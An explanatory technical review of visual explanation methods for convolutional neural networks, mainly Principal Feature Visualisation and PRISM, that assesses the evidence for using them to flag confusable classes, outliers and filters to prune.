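# Using visual explanations to detect problematic classes, outliers and candidates for pruning in convolutional neural networks

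## What a feature-level explanation shows, and the uses claimed for it

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that learns from labelled examples to sort images into classes such as "wolf", "coyote" or "laptop". Training adjusts millions of numerical weights until most of its answers are right, but reading those weights doesn't reveal why it classified one photograph as a wolf and another as a coyote. Researchers have therefore devised visual explanations, which are pictures computed from values inside the network to mark what in an image led to the answer. Most methods explain one prediction at a time, but some researchers have proposed using the pictures to check whole classifiers, to find classes and images that cause trouble, and to choose parts of a network to delete so that it becomes smaller or faster.

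### From pixels to class scores

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers. The first convolutional layer holds a set of small grids of weights, called filters. The network slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. *Cosmological model discrimination with Deep Learning* (2017), which applies CNNs to cosmology, gives the operation as

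FM(i, j) = Σₖ Σₗ I(i + k, j + l) · F(k, l)

where I is the image, F the filter and FM the resulting feature map. (For a colour image the filter has one grid of weights per colour, and the network adds the three results.) A high value, or activation, at some position means that the patch there fits the pattern in the weights. The network also adds a learned constant and usually replaces negative values with zero, a step called ReLU. "Filter" here means the weights of one learned detector, and "channel" means its output.

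The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps, and each further layer does the same, so the patterns grow more complex. *CNN Explainer* (Wang, Turko and colleagues, 2020), a teaching tool for beginners, gives edges as an example of what early layers extract and car headlights as an example from later ones. Pooling layers in between shrink the maps. At the end, fully connected layers combine all the remaining activations into a class score for each class, and the softmax function rescales the scores so that they sum to one. The class with the highest score is the network's answer.

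VGG-16 appears often in this literature. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) describes the family it belongs to, networks of 16 to 19 layers with very small (3 × 3) filters. A layer table in the master's thesis *Deep Learning for Visual Recognition* (2016) shows that VGG-16 widens from 64 filters in the first layer to 512 in the last convolutional layers. It ends in 1,000 outputs, one for each class in ImageNet-1k, the standard collection of over a million labelled photographs. The table also shows why people want to prune such networks. VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, 103 million of them in the first fully connected layer. A filter in the last convolutional layer has only 4,609 parameters, but its shrunken feature map passes 49 values to each of the 4,096 units in the first fully connected layer, so deleting the filter also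 removes 200,704 weights from that layer.

### One heatmap, or several features

Take a photograph that the network classifies as a timber wolf. A saliency map is a heatmap of the regions that most affected the score for "wolf". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the best-known ways to compute it. Their method measures how much the class score yᶜ would change with a small change in each activation of the last convolutional layer, and averages the result over all Z positions of a feature map Aᵏ. That gives each channel k one weight for the class c:

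αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

It then adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and discards negative values:

Lᶜ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏ)

For VGG-16 the result is a coarse 14 × 14 grid, which the program stretches over the photograph. The sum over k loses detail because it reduces the activations from 512 channels to one number per cell. If the wolf's head lights up, the fur, the ears and the eyes may all have contributed to the same bright patch.

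Selvaraju and colleagues noted this limitation in their own map, which easily located the cat in a picture but left unclear why the network had answered "tiger cat" in particular. They multiplied the map by a finer, pixel-level picture, which brought out the stripes and the pointed ears. Szandała and Maciejewski (2022), in *PRISM*, tried both versions on wolves and coyotes. The plain heatmap marked the head and body of both animals, and they wrote that even with the finer version, a viewer could not tell which feature separates the two species.

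A feature-level explanation keeps the features apart. For the same wolf it would show the fur as one region, the ears as another and the eyes as a third, each with its own colour or its own map. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, get such maps by running the class score backwards through the network. Each unit j divides the relevance Rⱼ that it has received among its inputs, in proportion to what each input i contributed:

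Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i and zⱼ is the sum of all contributions. Applying this rule back to the pixels produces an ordinary heatmap. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) extends the method by blocking every channel except a chosen one on the way back, so that each channel gets its own heatmap, along with sample images in which that channel mattered most. For a photograph of a woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted the head. The separate maps showed a channel for red spots and one for black eyes at the head, two for dots on the torso, and one for stripes on the wings. The researchers chose these names by looking at the sample images and applying what they call their "subjective understanding", so a label such as "fur" or "eyes" is already an interpretation.

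A feature can also be present in an image without contributing to its classification. CRP traces relevance for a class, whereas PRISM (Principal Image Sections Mapping) colours the strongest patterns of activation in a batch of images, regardless of class. In a photograph of a dog beside a mushroom, it coloured both, although the top-scoring classes were all canine. Szandała and Maciejewski, who developed PRISM, call its failure to indicate importance its biggest setback and suggest blending in a saliency map.

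### The claims as Szandała and Maciejewski made them

The first PRISM paper, *TorchPRISM* (Szandała, 2021), presented a tool that let users see the features a network had identified and compare them across images. It mentioned neither automatic detection nor pruning. Szandała and Maciejewski (2022) mention both, but only as future possibilities. They describe the method as one for manual investigation and write that their next step will be to improve its clustering, which would give them "an automated detector of problematic classes and possible outliers". They then list applications that the focus on single features "could" bring, from a better understanding of classification "through automated validation, to pruning of the network".

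The claim about classes rests on what the paper calls a first draft, a clustering of PRISM's output for five kinds of canine. The paper has no experiments on outliers or pruning. These uses are therefore proposals, and evidence for or against them has to come mostly from other people's work. Searching for that evidence is difficult because each of the key terms refers to several different things.

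### Problematic classes, outliers and prunable filters

The draft on canines dealt with classes that the network confuses. This is usually recorded in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network assigns images of each true class to each predicted class. Some confusion comes from overlapping class definitions rather than from the network. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) ran OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, on ImageNet's training images of "laptop" and "notebook". It classified 35.8% of the "laptop" images as "laptop" and 44.6% as "notebook". The official definitions of the two classes overlap, and the researchers see little choice but to merge them or stop penalising the swap. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists other such pairs, including "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

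Low accuracy on a class is a separate problem, and the test set can cause it. Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" show mostly canoes, while the validation images show only kayaks. A network may have learned to recognise canoes and still do badly on that class. The test set can also make a network look better than it is. 34 of the 50 validation images for "planetarium" show the same building in Buenos Aires, so a network that recognises this one building will appear to recognise planetariums in general.

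A class can also be problematic despite excellent accuracy if the network relies on a spurious feature, a cue that accompanies the object in the data but is not part of it. Achtibat and colleagues found VGG-16 channels that respond to a watermark printed across a photograph of a safe. The network could still recognise the safe after they switched off the 20 most relevant filters one after another, so the watermark had helped but was not essential. One of these filters also helped with "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs carry similar watermarks. Accuracy on ImageNet would not have exposed this, because the watermark is a useful cue in that dataset.

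Bad labels can also make a class problematic. ImageNet's "tiger cat" class is meant to contain striped domestic cats, but OpenCLIP classified 23.8% of its training images as tigers, which Kisel and colleagues consider a fair estimate of the true share. A CNN trained on these images will learn to label tigers as tiger cats. An explanation showing that it answered "tiger cat" because of a tiger's face would then be accurate, and the repair would have to start with the labels. If a program only flags "tiger cat" as problematic, the user still has to work out whether to relabel images, merge classes, collect better test data or retrain.

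"Outlier" is also ambiguous. It can mean a mislabelled image, an atypical image of the right class, or an out-of-distribution (OOD) image, which is of a kind absent from the training data, such as an X-ray given to a classifier of animals. Most real cases are less clear than the X-ray. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) shows a vole labelled "polecat". The label is wrong, but ImageNet-1k has no class for voles, so no right label exists either. *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification* (2022) treats a guitar-shaped birthday cake labelled "acoustic guitar" as mislabelled, though it could equally be considered a very atypical guitar. The choice matters in practice because people correct mislabelled images but may want to keep atypical ones, since a network needs some unusual examples to learn from.

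A filter may be a candidate for pruning because it is redundant (other filters do the same job), inactive (its output is nearly always zero), or irrelevant to the task (it responds, but the classes of interest do not depend on it). Similar pictures are weak evidence of redundancy. Achtibat and colleagues examined four VGG-16 filters that all respond to buttons and keys, and whose activation maps partly coincide. Filters for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and against "laptop", while a filter for keyboard layouts did the opposite. Merging them would have removed a distinction the network was using. A fourth filter was active on images of remote controls but had no relevance for that class. It was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards, so its irrelevance to one class did not make it safe to prune. The network also uses the watermark filter for legitimate features, such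 as a puma's whiskers and spider webs, and the researchers warn that pruning it could harm those classes.

The three uses also affect each other. *CNNPruner* (2020), which presents a visual tool for pruning, examines images on which a network got worse as it was pruned. One was labelled "buildings" but showed mostly street, and the paper recommends removing it from the test set. The label does look doubtful, but looking for bad labels only among the pruned network's mistakes, and deleting those images, will make the pruned network look better than it is.

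### Three questions to ask of each case

With so many possible meanings, an attractive picture and a plausible story about it prove little, but researchers have often settled for them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed over 300 papers from major conferences that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, and one in five tested the method with users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports a much lower rate of evaluation with people, 0.7%, but it compares a keyword-filtered group of 237 papers with the whole literature on explainable AI. The filter will have missed any study whose abstract did not use the expected words.

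The stronger experiments have ground truth (an independently known answer), a baseline that uses no picture, and a result that depends on the picture rather than on a number computed from the activations.

Ground truth matters because a strange-looking explanation can come from a fault in the network or in the explanation method, and, as Nauta and colleagues point out, closer inspection will not show which. Natural data seldom provide a firm ground truth. When Kisel and colleagues compared earlier efforts to correct ImageNet's validation labels, they found that the studies agreed on only 33% of the set. Researchers can create a known answer by planting a fault. Achtibat and colleagues trained one classifier to depend on a thick black border around the image and another to ignore it, then asked people to judge from explanations whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, participants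 recognised the border's influence in 89.1% of the cases where it existed and correctly ruled it out in 72.6% of the others. With Integrated Gradients, a common heatmap method, both figures were close to the 50% expected from guessing, yet those participants reported the highest confidence, so confidence is evidently a poor substitute for ground truth.

Visual explanations should be judged against a confusion matrix, which takes almost no effort to produce and will show that a network mixes up wolves and coyotes, provided labelled test images exist. To improve on it, a picture has to reveal the confusion earlier, require fewer labels, or indicate something about the cause. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, report that when Adebayo and colleagues introduced proper controls for saliency maps, many methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers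 had reset all the network's weights. The map often resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask that claims about a model's insides be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone uses them to evaluate it. The claim that a network will confuse two classes on new images meets that standard, since those images can prove it wrong, but the claim that it "attends to the head" mostly does not.

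Papers on visual tools often leave open whether the picture itself was needed for the result. Szandała and Maciejewski fed PRISM's colour values into a clustering algorithm. Nobody had to look at the colours for that step, and the original activations might have worked as well or better. Similarly, a program can prune by relevance, ranking filters and deleting the lowest, without drawing anything. A person does need something to look at to recognise that a filter responds to a watermark and to decide that watermarks should not count, but the picture can still mislead them. Leavitt and Morcos warn that a vivid graphic produces a feeling of understanding whether or not it is faithful, and *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) raises the possibility that someone could build "fooling circuits" into a network to make its feature visualisations deceptive.

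## Principal Feature Visualisation: predicting which classes a network will confuse

In *Principal Feature Visualisation in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Bakken, Kvam and colleagues in Norway coloured the features in small batches of photographs, predicted by eye from the colours which classes a network would get wrong, and then trained the network to check. Few papers on visual explanations test a prediction this way. The result is partly encouraging, although the published numbers should be interpreted with some care. Two years later, Szandała and Maciejewski suggested a similar but automated detector of problematic classes.

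### From feature maps to three colours

Principal Feature Visualisation (PFV) starts from the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16 this layer produces 512 numbers, one per channel, at each of 14 × 14 positions in an image, so a batch of six photographs has 6 × 196 = 1,176 positions. PFV arranges the numbers in a matrix with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and subtracts each column's mean. Call the result X. Every entry now gives the amount by which a channel at some position departs from that channel's average over the batch. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, then splits X into three parts:

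X = U S Vᵀ

Each column of V is a direction in activation space, a list of 512 weights for mixing the channels. S is a diagonal matrix of singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ …, which measure how much X varies along each direction. Multiplying both sides by V gives the principal components:

U S = X V = [d₁ d₂ … dᵣ]

The first component, d₁, has one value for each of the 1,176 positions. It is the mixture of channels that varies most across the batch. The second is the mixture that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on down the list. Component k carries the share sₖ² / Σⱼ sⱼ² of the total variance. PFV keeps d₁, d₂ and d₃ and displays them as red, green and blue. (The paper prints the matrix with channels as rows, but US yields a value per position only if the positions are the rows, which is how Szandała and Maciejewski write the same decomposition for PRISM.)

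At this stage each photograph has a coloured grid of 14 × 14 cells. PFV enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by interpolation and multiplies it by a map of how active the earlier layers were. For image b and layer l, it adds up all the channels at each position, then enlarges and adds the maps from the layers before the last one, N:

Aₗᵇ(i, j) = Σ_c Fₗ(b, c, i, j)

Aᵇ = Σₗ P(Aₗᵇ), for l = 1, …, N − 1

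Here Fₗ is the feature map of layer l, c runs over its channels, and P stands for enlargement. If Dᵇ holds the three components for image b, the finished picture is

Picture(b) = normalise(Aᵇ ∘ P(Dᵇ))

where ∘ multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. Bakken and colleagues do not define "normalise". Szandała, in the first version of PRISM, clips the values to between −1 and 1 and rescales them to between 0 and 1.

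The weighting dims the background, which still had a lot of colour in the unweighted components. It also makes the pictures look more precise than the features are. The crisp edge of a dog's ear comes from the earlier layers, while the colour inside it comes from cells that each cover a large block of the photograph.

The procedure needs one forward pass through the network and no class labels, whereas Grad-CAM needs a backward pass for every class it explains. In its documentation, Lightly, which offers software for training vision models, has since applied the same technique to vision transformers, a different kind of network, which processes an image as a grid of patches.

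### Colours hold only within one batch

Colours in PFV have no fixed meaning, because the means and the directions in V both come from the images in the batch. Replacing some of the images can change what every colour represents. The sign of a component is also arbitrary, because negating a column of U and the matching column of V leaves their product the same.

Bakken and colleagues demonstrated the effect with VGG-16. In a batch of six photographs of dogs and cats, the colours separated dogs, cats and background. When they processed photographs one at a time, the colours marked parts such as ears and noses instead. They present this as a useful control, because a user who wants to compare two breeds can fill the batch with those breeds and get a finer division. But it makes automatic checking harder, because the same colour can mean something different in the next batch. A program would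 have to compute the means and directions once, on a reference set, and apply them unchanged to new images.

Bakken and colleagues also checked that the picture depends on what the network has learned. They used a test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), in which Adebayo and colleagues reset a network's weights either all at once or layer by layer. When Bakken and colleagues ran PFV on an untrained VGG-16 with random weights, the picture looked completely different from the trained network's.

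This test is easy to pass. The comparison between pictures was made by eye, with no measure of similarity. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome of such tests depends on the images used. On tasks designed to control for this, two rival methods both passed, which left no reason to prefer either. Passing does make it unlikely that PFV merely traces edges in the photograph, but a picture can depend on the network's weights and still leave out whatever decided the classification.

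### High variance is not the same as importance

The paper describes PFV as focusing on variance among features "instead of evidence for a decision", and states that the colours have no direct connection to the final classification. *Principal feature visualization*, a web page from SINTEF, the research institute where the method originated, describes PFV less carefully, as highlighting the most "important" pixels for the network's decision.

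A made-up example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a layer has three channels, A, B and C, and an image has four positions. In a class score, the weights are 0.1 for A, 0 for B and 50 for C.

| Position | A | B | C | Contribution to the class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.2 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.0 |

The channel means are 2, 2 and 0.1. After subtracting them, A and B deviate by 2 at every position and C by 0.1. The squared deviations add up to 16 for A, 16 for B and 0.04 for C, or 32.04 in all. A and B always move in opposite directions, so a single component, (A − B)/√2, captures both. It accounts for 32/32.04, or 99.9%, of the variance and includes nothing from C.

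That component gives positions 1 and 2 one colour and positions 3 and 4 another. But positions 1 and 3 each contribute about 10 to the class score, while positions 2 and 4 contribute almost nothing. C's deviations change the score by 5, compared with only 0.2 for A's. With so few channels, C would still become the second component and get its own faint colour. In VGG-16, three colours have to represent 512 channels, and Bakken and colleagues do not report how much of the variance those three captured in any of their batches.

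Trained networks do show this kind of imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, an easy one that depends linearly on the input and a hard one that does not. The network got both right on every test example, yet in the layer just before the output, the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the leading principal components showed clear clusters for the easy property and almost no trace of the hard one.

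The imbalance comes partly from the order of learning. In experiments from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), the gap narrowed when the network learned the hard property first. The paper also found that how common a feature is in the data has an effect, and it reports similar biases in convolutional networks. These biases matter particularly for closely related classes. If a network learns early to recognise fur and only later to tell a wolf from a coyote, the difference between the two animals could easily fall outside the first three components.

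Principal components can also include variation that the network never uses. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), which proposes an alternative, looked for features with no apparent effect on later layers. In a middle layer, it found around 14 such features among the principal components and three among its own, over five random seeds. A strong colour in PFV may therefore mark something irrelevant to the network's answer, and two classes with the same colour may still differ in a way that the network can use.

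### Springer spaniels in the water

Bakken and colleagues first used PFV to explain errors that had already happened. They gave VGG-16 a few new photographs of English springer spaniels, one of ImageNet's 120 dog breeds. All the photographs it misclassified showed dogs in water. The researchers wanted to know whether the errors were caused by the water, by parts of the dogs' bodies being hidden, or by something else.

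For each failure, they gathered six correctly classified photographs for comparison, three of springers and three of the class the network had wrongly chosen. They compared the colours across the batch and counted the red, green and blue pixels in the foreground.

VGG-16 labelled one of the springers a goose with 86% confidence. In the visualisation, its head was red like those of the other springers, but the rest of its body lacked their red and was strongly green like the geese. The network labelled another dog a Sussex spaniel with 40% confidence. In that batch, green marked the white fur on the front of the springers. This dog had no green patch there, and Sussex spaniels have no white fur. The researchers concluded that water hiding parts of the dogs' bodies most likely caused the errors.

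The Sussex case is quite persuasive, because a person can check the photograph for what the missing colour corresponds to. The explanation for the goose is harder to accept. Every failed photograph had both water and a partly hidden dog, so either could explain the failures, and the green on the body could be due to the wet surroundings as easily as to the absence of fur. Photographs of springers behind a wall, or in water too shallow to hide them, would have separated the two explanations. Painting out the water and reclassifying the photograph would have been even quicker. Bakken and colleagues did neither, so their explanation is a reasonable but untested hypothesis.

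### The predictions for Pascal VOC

The second experiment, which does include a test, concerns transfer learning, in which someone adapts a network trained on one dataset to another, usually because the new one is small. The new dataset, Pascal VOC2012, contains photographs of 20 classes of everyday objects, animals and vehicles. Bakken and colleagues wanted to use PFV to predict, before any retraining, which of these classes would cause difficulty for a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet.

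The analysis began with one random image from each class. The animals appeared in similar colours, and vehicles and bicycles in different ones. Chair, sofa and potted plant gave only weak responses. In the image for dining table, the network responded mainly to the objects on the table.

The researchers made a second batch to look more closely at the animals, with four random images each of dogs, cats, cows, horses and sheep. Cats and dogs now looked distinct from the other three, which still looked alike. From the two batches, the researchers predicted that the network would rarely confuse cats with dogs, would confuse cows, horses and sheep more often, and would perform poorly on chair, dining table and sofa.

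Then they retrained only the final fully connected layer of VGG-16 on Pascal VOC, using images that contained a single class. This favours PFV, because the new classifier had exactly the features that PFV had coloured. If they had retrained the whole network, the convolutional features would have changed after the prediction.

The furniture prediction held up. The confusion matrix for the validation images gives 73% for chair, 54% for dining table and 73% for sofa, and the paper names these as the three worst classes. For the animals it prints the following percentages:

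| | Cat | Cow | Dog | Horse | Sheep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 95 | 0 | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cow | 0 | 86 | 0.26 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Dog | 5.5 | 1.6 | 91 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Horse | 0 | 8.9 | 1.1 | 82 | 2.3 |
| Sheep | 0.24 | 11 | 0.79 | 1.5 | 83 |

As predicted, the network confused cows with horses (5.4% and 8.9%, depending on the direction) and with sheep (6.9% and 11%). The prediction about hoofed animals was wrong for horses and sheep, which the network confused in only 2.3% and 1.5% of cases, although their colours also looked alike. It confused cats and dogs, which were expected to cause little confusion, in 2.6% and 5.5% of cases.

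Potted plant also fits badly. Its response was as weak as those of chair and sofa, but the network scored 82% on it, the same as on horse. The researchers included potted plant when they described the picture, but replaced it with dining table in their prediction without saying why. A fixed rule that a weak response means poor accuracy would have been wrong about potted plant. The researchers also did not predict the largest confusion among the furniture classes, 19% between chair and sofa. They predicted only that the network would do badly on both classes.

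### What the printed percentages can bear

The matrix has a fault, because the entries in its cow column add up to 107.5% and so can't be shares of one set of images. The row entries can't be such shares either. Everingham and Winn (2012), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2012 (VOC2012) Development Kit*, list only 154 validation images that contain sheep, so one image would be 0.65%, more than the 0.24% printed in the sheep row.

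If rows stand for the true class, as is usual, mistakenly dividing each count by the number of images in the column's class instead of the row's would explain both oddities. The values in the cow column then correspond to whole numbers of images out of 123, those in the sheep column to whole numbers out of 130, and the cow row adds up to exactly 123 images. This is a reconstruction from rounded figures. If it is right, the accuracies on the diagonal are correct, and the comparisons between the confusions among cows, horses and sheep, and between cats and dogs, still hold because those values shift by less than one percentage point.

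The same reconstruction makes the result for dining tables look less reliable. The 54% and the 7.7% elsewhere in that column fit 7 images and 1 image out of 13, though multiples of 13 would also fit. Everingham and Winn count 269 validation images with a dining table, but photographs of tables usually also show chairs, bottles or people, so the restriction to a single class would have discarded most of them. With 7 correct out of 13, the underlying accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 80%.

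The restriction would also have left few dining tables to train on. PFV had suggested that the network's ImageNet features suited tables poorly, but the network may instead have done badly on the class because it had seen so few examples. Comparing classes with equal numbers of training images would settle this.

It is also unclear how much the visualisation added. Someone who had never seen a PFV image might well have guessed that a network would confuse cows with horses and sheep, and Bakken and colleagues did not collect such guesses. Nor did they try a purely numerical baseline, such as averaging the 512 channels over each image and measuring the distances between classes, which would use the same few photographs but keep all the channels instead of three mixtures of them. Retraining only the last layer also takes fairly little computation, so PFV would be most useful to someone who has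 a handful of labelled images per class, too few for a confusion matrix, and must decide whether to collect more.

With samples that small, the choice of images could matter a great deal. In their supplementary material, Bakken and colleagues include three more batches of all 20 classes and several batches of three classes, one of them chair, sofa and dining table. They could have used these to check whether new images lead to the same predictions, but they present the pictures without scoring them.

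The paper mentions outliers only for the animal batch, where one dog and one cat looked different from the rest of their classes. The researchers suggested that these might be difficult examples, or that the difference might come from ImageNet's many separate breeds of cat and dog. They did not report whether the retrained network misclassified either image. With four images per class, one unusual photograph makes up a quarter of its class and also helps determine the components that make it look unusual.

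## PRISM: clustering feature colours to flag ambiguous classes

Principal Image Sections Mapping (PRISM) gets its colours from the same decomposition as PFV. Szandała released it in 2021 as TorchPRISM, a package for the machine-learning library PyTorch, and developed it further with Maciejewski. Their additions come after the decomposition. PRISM enlarges the picture differently from PFV, and it can pick out the colours that images share, blend in a saliency map, and pass the colours to a clustering algorithm. The clustering is the most relevant addition for finding problematic classes, because PFV users had to compare the colours by eye. So far the published evidence for the clustering is one figure with five classes.

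### Enlarging and sorting the colours

PFV enlarges its grid of 14 × 14 coloured cells in one go. PRISM does it in stages, using a technique called gradual extrapolation, which Szandała (2021), in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Saliency Visualizations with Gradual Extrapolation*, proposed for sharpening saliency maps. At each stage the program enlarges the map to the size of an earlier layer and multiplies it by that layer's average activation:

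Wₗ(i, j) = (1/K) Σ_c Fₗ(c, i, j)

Mₗ₋₁ = P(Mₗ) ∘ Wₗ₋₁ / max(Wₗ₋₁)

l counts the stages at which pooling shrank the feature maps, K is the number of channels, F is the feature map, P is the enlargement and M is the map so far. Dividing by the largest value keeps the weights between 0 and 1. VGG-16 needs four doublings to go from 14 cells across to the 224 pixels of its usual input.

Because the weights are multiplied, a low weight in one layer is enough to dim a position. If the four weights at a position are 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 1, their product is 0.09. Adding them, as PFV does, gives 3 out of a possible 4.

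Szandała tested the technique on saliency maps for five photographs: a golden retriever, two black widow spiders and two pictures of wolves. He had VGG-16 classify only the regions that each map highlighted. With plain Grad-CAM maps, the network still recognised the retriever and the wolves but classified the spiders as a plastic bag and a croquet ball. With the sharpened maps, it classified one spider correctly, at 65% confidence, and the other as a tick, but it now ranked "ice bear" above "golden retriever" for the dog, at 40% to 27%. Szandała concluded that the technique brings out the shape of objects but is "not an explicit improvement" on the best saliency maps, and that it cannot correct a map that marked the wrong place. In the TorchPRISM documentation, Szandała and Maciejewski warn that it may not work properly on networks outside the VGG family.

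The documentation describes two more views, both of which round the colours to a limited number of tints. One keeps only the features that all images in the batch share, and the other keeps only the unique ones. Either could make it much easier to compare colours by eye. But rounding creates arbitrary borders. If one falls at 0.50, values of 0.49 and 0.51 count as different features, while 0.51 and 0.74 may count as the same one. A feature can therefore look unique because of a tiny difference in activation. TorchPRISM also plots the variance of the principal components, so users can see how much the three colours leave out.

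### Swapping the eyes of a wolf and a coyote

In the main experiment of the 2022 paper, Szandała and Maciejewski looked for the features that VGG-16 uses to distinguish timber wolves from coyotes. They first ran PRISM on photographs of whole animals. Paws, tails and backs had similar colours in both species, but the heads differed. They then cropped the photographs to the heads and ran PRISM again, and most of the colours matched except around the eyes and ears. When they cropped to the top of the head, the ears matched but the eyes did not. A last crop left only the eyes, which they concluded contributed most to the distinction.

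They then pasted the coyote's eyes onto the wolf and the wolf's eyes onto the coyote. In both cases, the original animal remained the network's top prediction, but with what they call a significant drop in confidence, and the other animal became the second prediction. They suggest that better blending might have had a larger effect.

The eye swap is the best evidence in the paper because it tests a prediction that could have failed. If the eyes had been irrelevant, swapping them should have had little effect beyond the damage caused by pasting. But the result does not establish that the eyes matter most, because the rest of the photograph still had more influence than they did, and the experiment did not swap any other part of the animal.

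The mouth is an obvious candidate. In the first PRISM paper, Szandała compared three photographs of wolves with one of a coyote and suggested that the main difference could be the mouth, which appeared as an aquamarine patch. The documentation similarly notes a dark patch around the wolves' noses that the coyote lacks. The mouth also seemed to dominate the classification of wolves in the gradual extrapolation article. In 2022, cropping to the top of the head removed the mouth before the final comparison, which left only the eyes or the ears as possible answers.

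A more general problem with cropping is that every crop is a new image and every new batch gets its own components. Bakken and colleagues showed with PFV that a narrower batch produces a finer division, so if someone keeps cropping, the colours will eventually separate something. In a photograph of a whole wolf, both eyes may fit within one 16-pixel-wide cell of the 14 × 14 grid. When a crop makes the eyes fill the frame, the network can respond to details that played no part when it classified the whole animal.

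A few more swaps would have helped a lot:

- Swapping the mouths, or the ears, would show whether the eyes have a larger effect than other parts of the head.
- Swapping a patch of fur of the same size would show how much an arbitrary piece of the other animal matters.
- Giving a wolf the eyes of another wolf would measure the damage from pasting alone, since the seams would be there but the species would not change.

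The rise of "coyote" to second place is also hard to interpret without knowing its original score. Szandała gives VGG-16's scores for two unaltered pictures of wolves, and in both "coyote" came third, behind "red wolf". Coyote scored 1% to red wolf's 8% in one picture, and 2% to 35% in the other. A small shift could make "coyote" the second guess for a photograph like the first, but it would take a large shift for one like the second. A fair test would report the change in the coyote score itself, over a few dozen photographs of each species.

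Szandała and Maciejewski considered whether Grad-CAM could have led them to the eyes. They judged its output hard to interpret and thought it would make a similar attack on the network much harder. But they ran Grad-CAM only on the original photographs, whereas they used PRISM with repeated cropping. Running Grad-CAM on the same crops, once for "coyote" and once for "timber wolf", would have been a better comparison. It might well have highlighted a different part of the face, and a swap could then have shown which method was right.

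### The mushroom beside the dog

PRISM coloured both the dog and the mushroom in one photograph, so a viewer might think that both were equally important. In the documentation, Szandała and Maciejewski write that VGG-16 correctly recognised the dog as a malamute and that the mushroom had no impact on the decision. This is plausible, because the top scores all went to canines. Painting over the mushroom and classifying the picture again would have tested it, since an object can raise or lower the score for "malamute" even when its own class scores far below the top.

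Their proposed remedy is to blend in a saliency map, for which TorchPRISM offers Grad-CAM and Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation, another heatmap method. If the saliency map is right, the mushroom fades and the dog keeps its colours. This makes PRISM less simple, because the user now has to choose a class to explain and run a backward pass for it.

Blending also corrects only the location. The saliency map can show that the dog's head mattered, but if the network recognised the malamute by a low-variance feature there, the blended picture would highlight the head in a colour that stands for a different feature. *Unlocking the black box of CNNs* (Szandala, 2023) presents PRISM as a way of visualising "the decision-making process", but the colours alone cannot show that process, and adding a saliency map shows only part of it.

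The opposite mistake, where an important feature gets no colour of its own, is harder to notice. In the first PRISM paper, Szandała reported that VGG-16 did not distinguish the red marks on a black widow's abdomen, which biologists consider the spider's most distinctive feature. In his article on gradual extrapolation, a sharpened Grad-CAM map for the same network highlighted precisely the red mark. The photographs may have differed, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other. But PRISM keeps only three components, so the absence of a separate colour is poor evidence that the network ignores a feature. A user who trusted the first picture might collect more photographs of red marks to fix a problem the network doesn't have.

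The mushroom would be a distraction when comparing malamutes with huskies, but someone looking for outliers might want to see it, because an unexpected object is one reason an image may not fit its class. Blending in a saliency map could hide such objects.

### Clustering five kinds of canine

To make the comparison automatic, Szandała and Maciejewski used PRISM's colours as input for a self-organising map. This is a grid of nodes, each with a list of numbers (its weights) as long as the description of an image. The algorithm takes an image x, finds the node b whose weights are closest to it, and moves that node and its neighbours towards the image:

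wᵢ ← wᵢ + η · h(i, b) · (x − wᵢ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The factor h(i, b) is 1 for the closest node and shrinks with distance from it on the grid. Suppose an image has the single value 0.8, the closest node has 0.6, and η is 0.5. The closest node moves to 0.7, and a neighbour at 0.4 with h = 0.5 moves to 0.5. After many steps, nearby nodes have similar weights, and similar images end up close together on the grid. The algorithm doesn't use class labels, which the user adds afterwards by giving each class a colour on the finished map.

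PRISM produces continuous colour values, so Szandała and Maciejewski first rounded them to a finite number of tints. According to the documentation, TorchPRISM writes a file listing the features in each image, and a separate script does the clustering. The five classes were coyote, grey fox, timber wolf, Samoyed and border collie. They concluded from the resulting map that coyotes "could be easily confused" with timber wolves and grey foxes, while Samoyeds and border collies were well separated from the rest.

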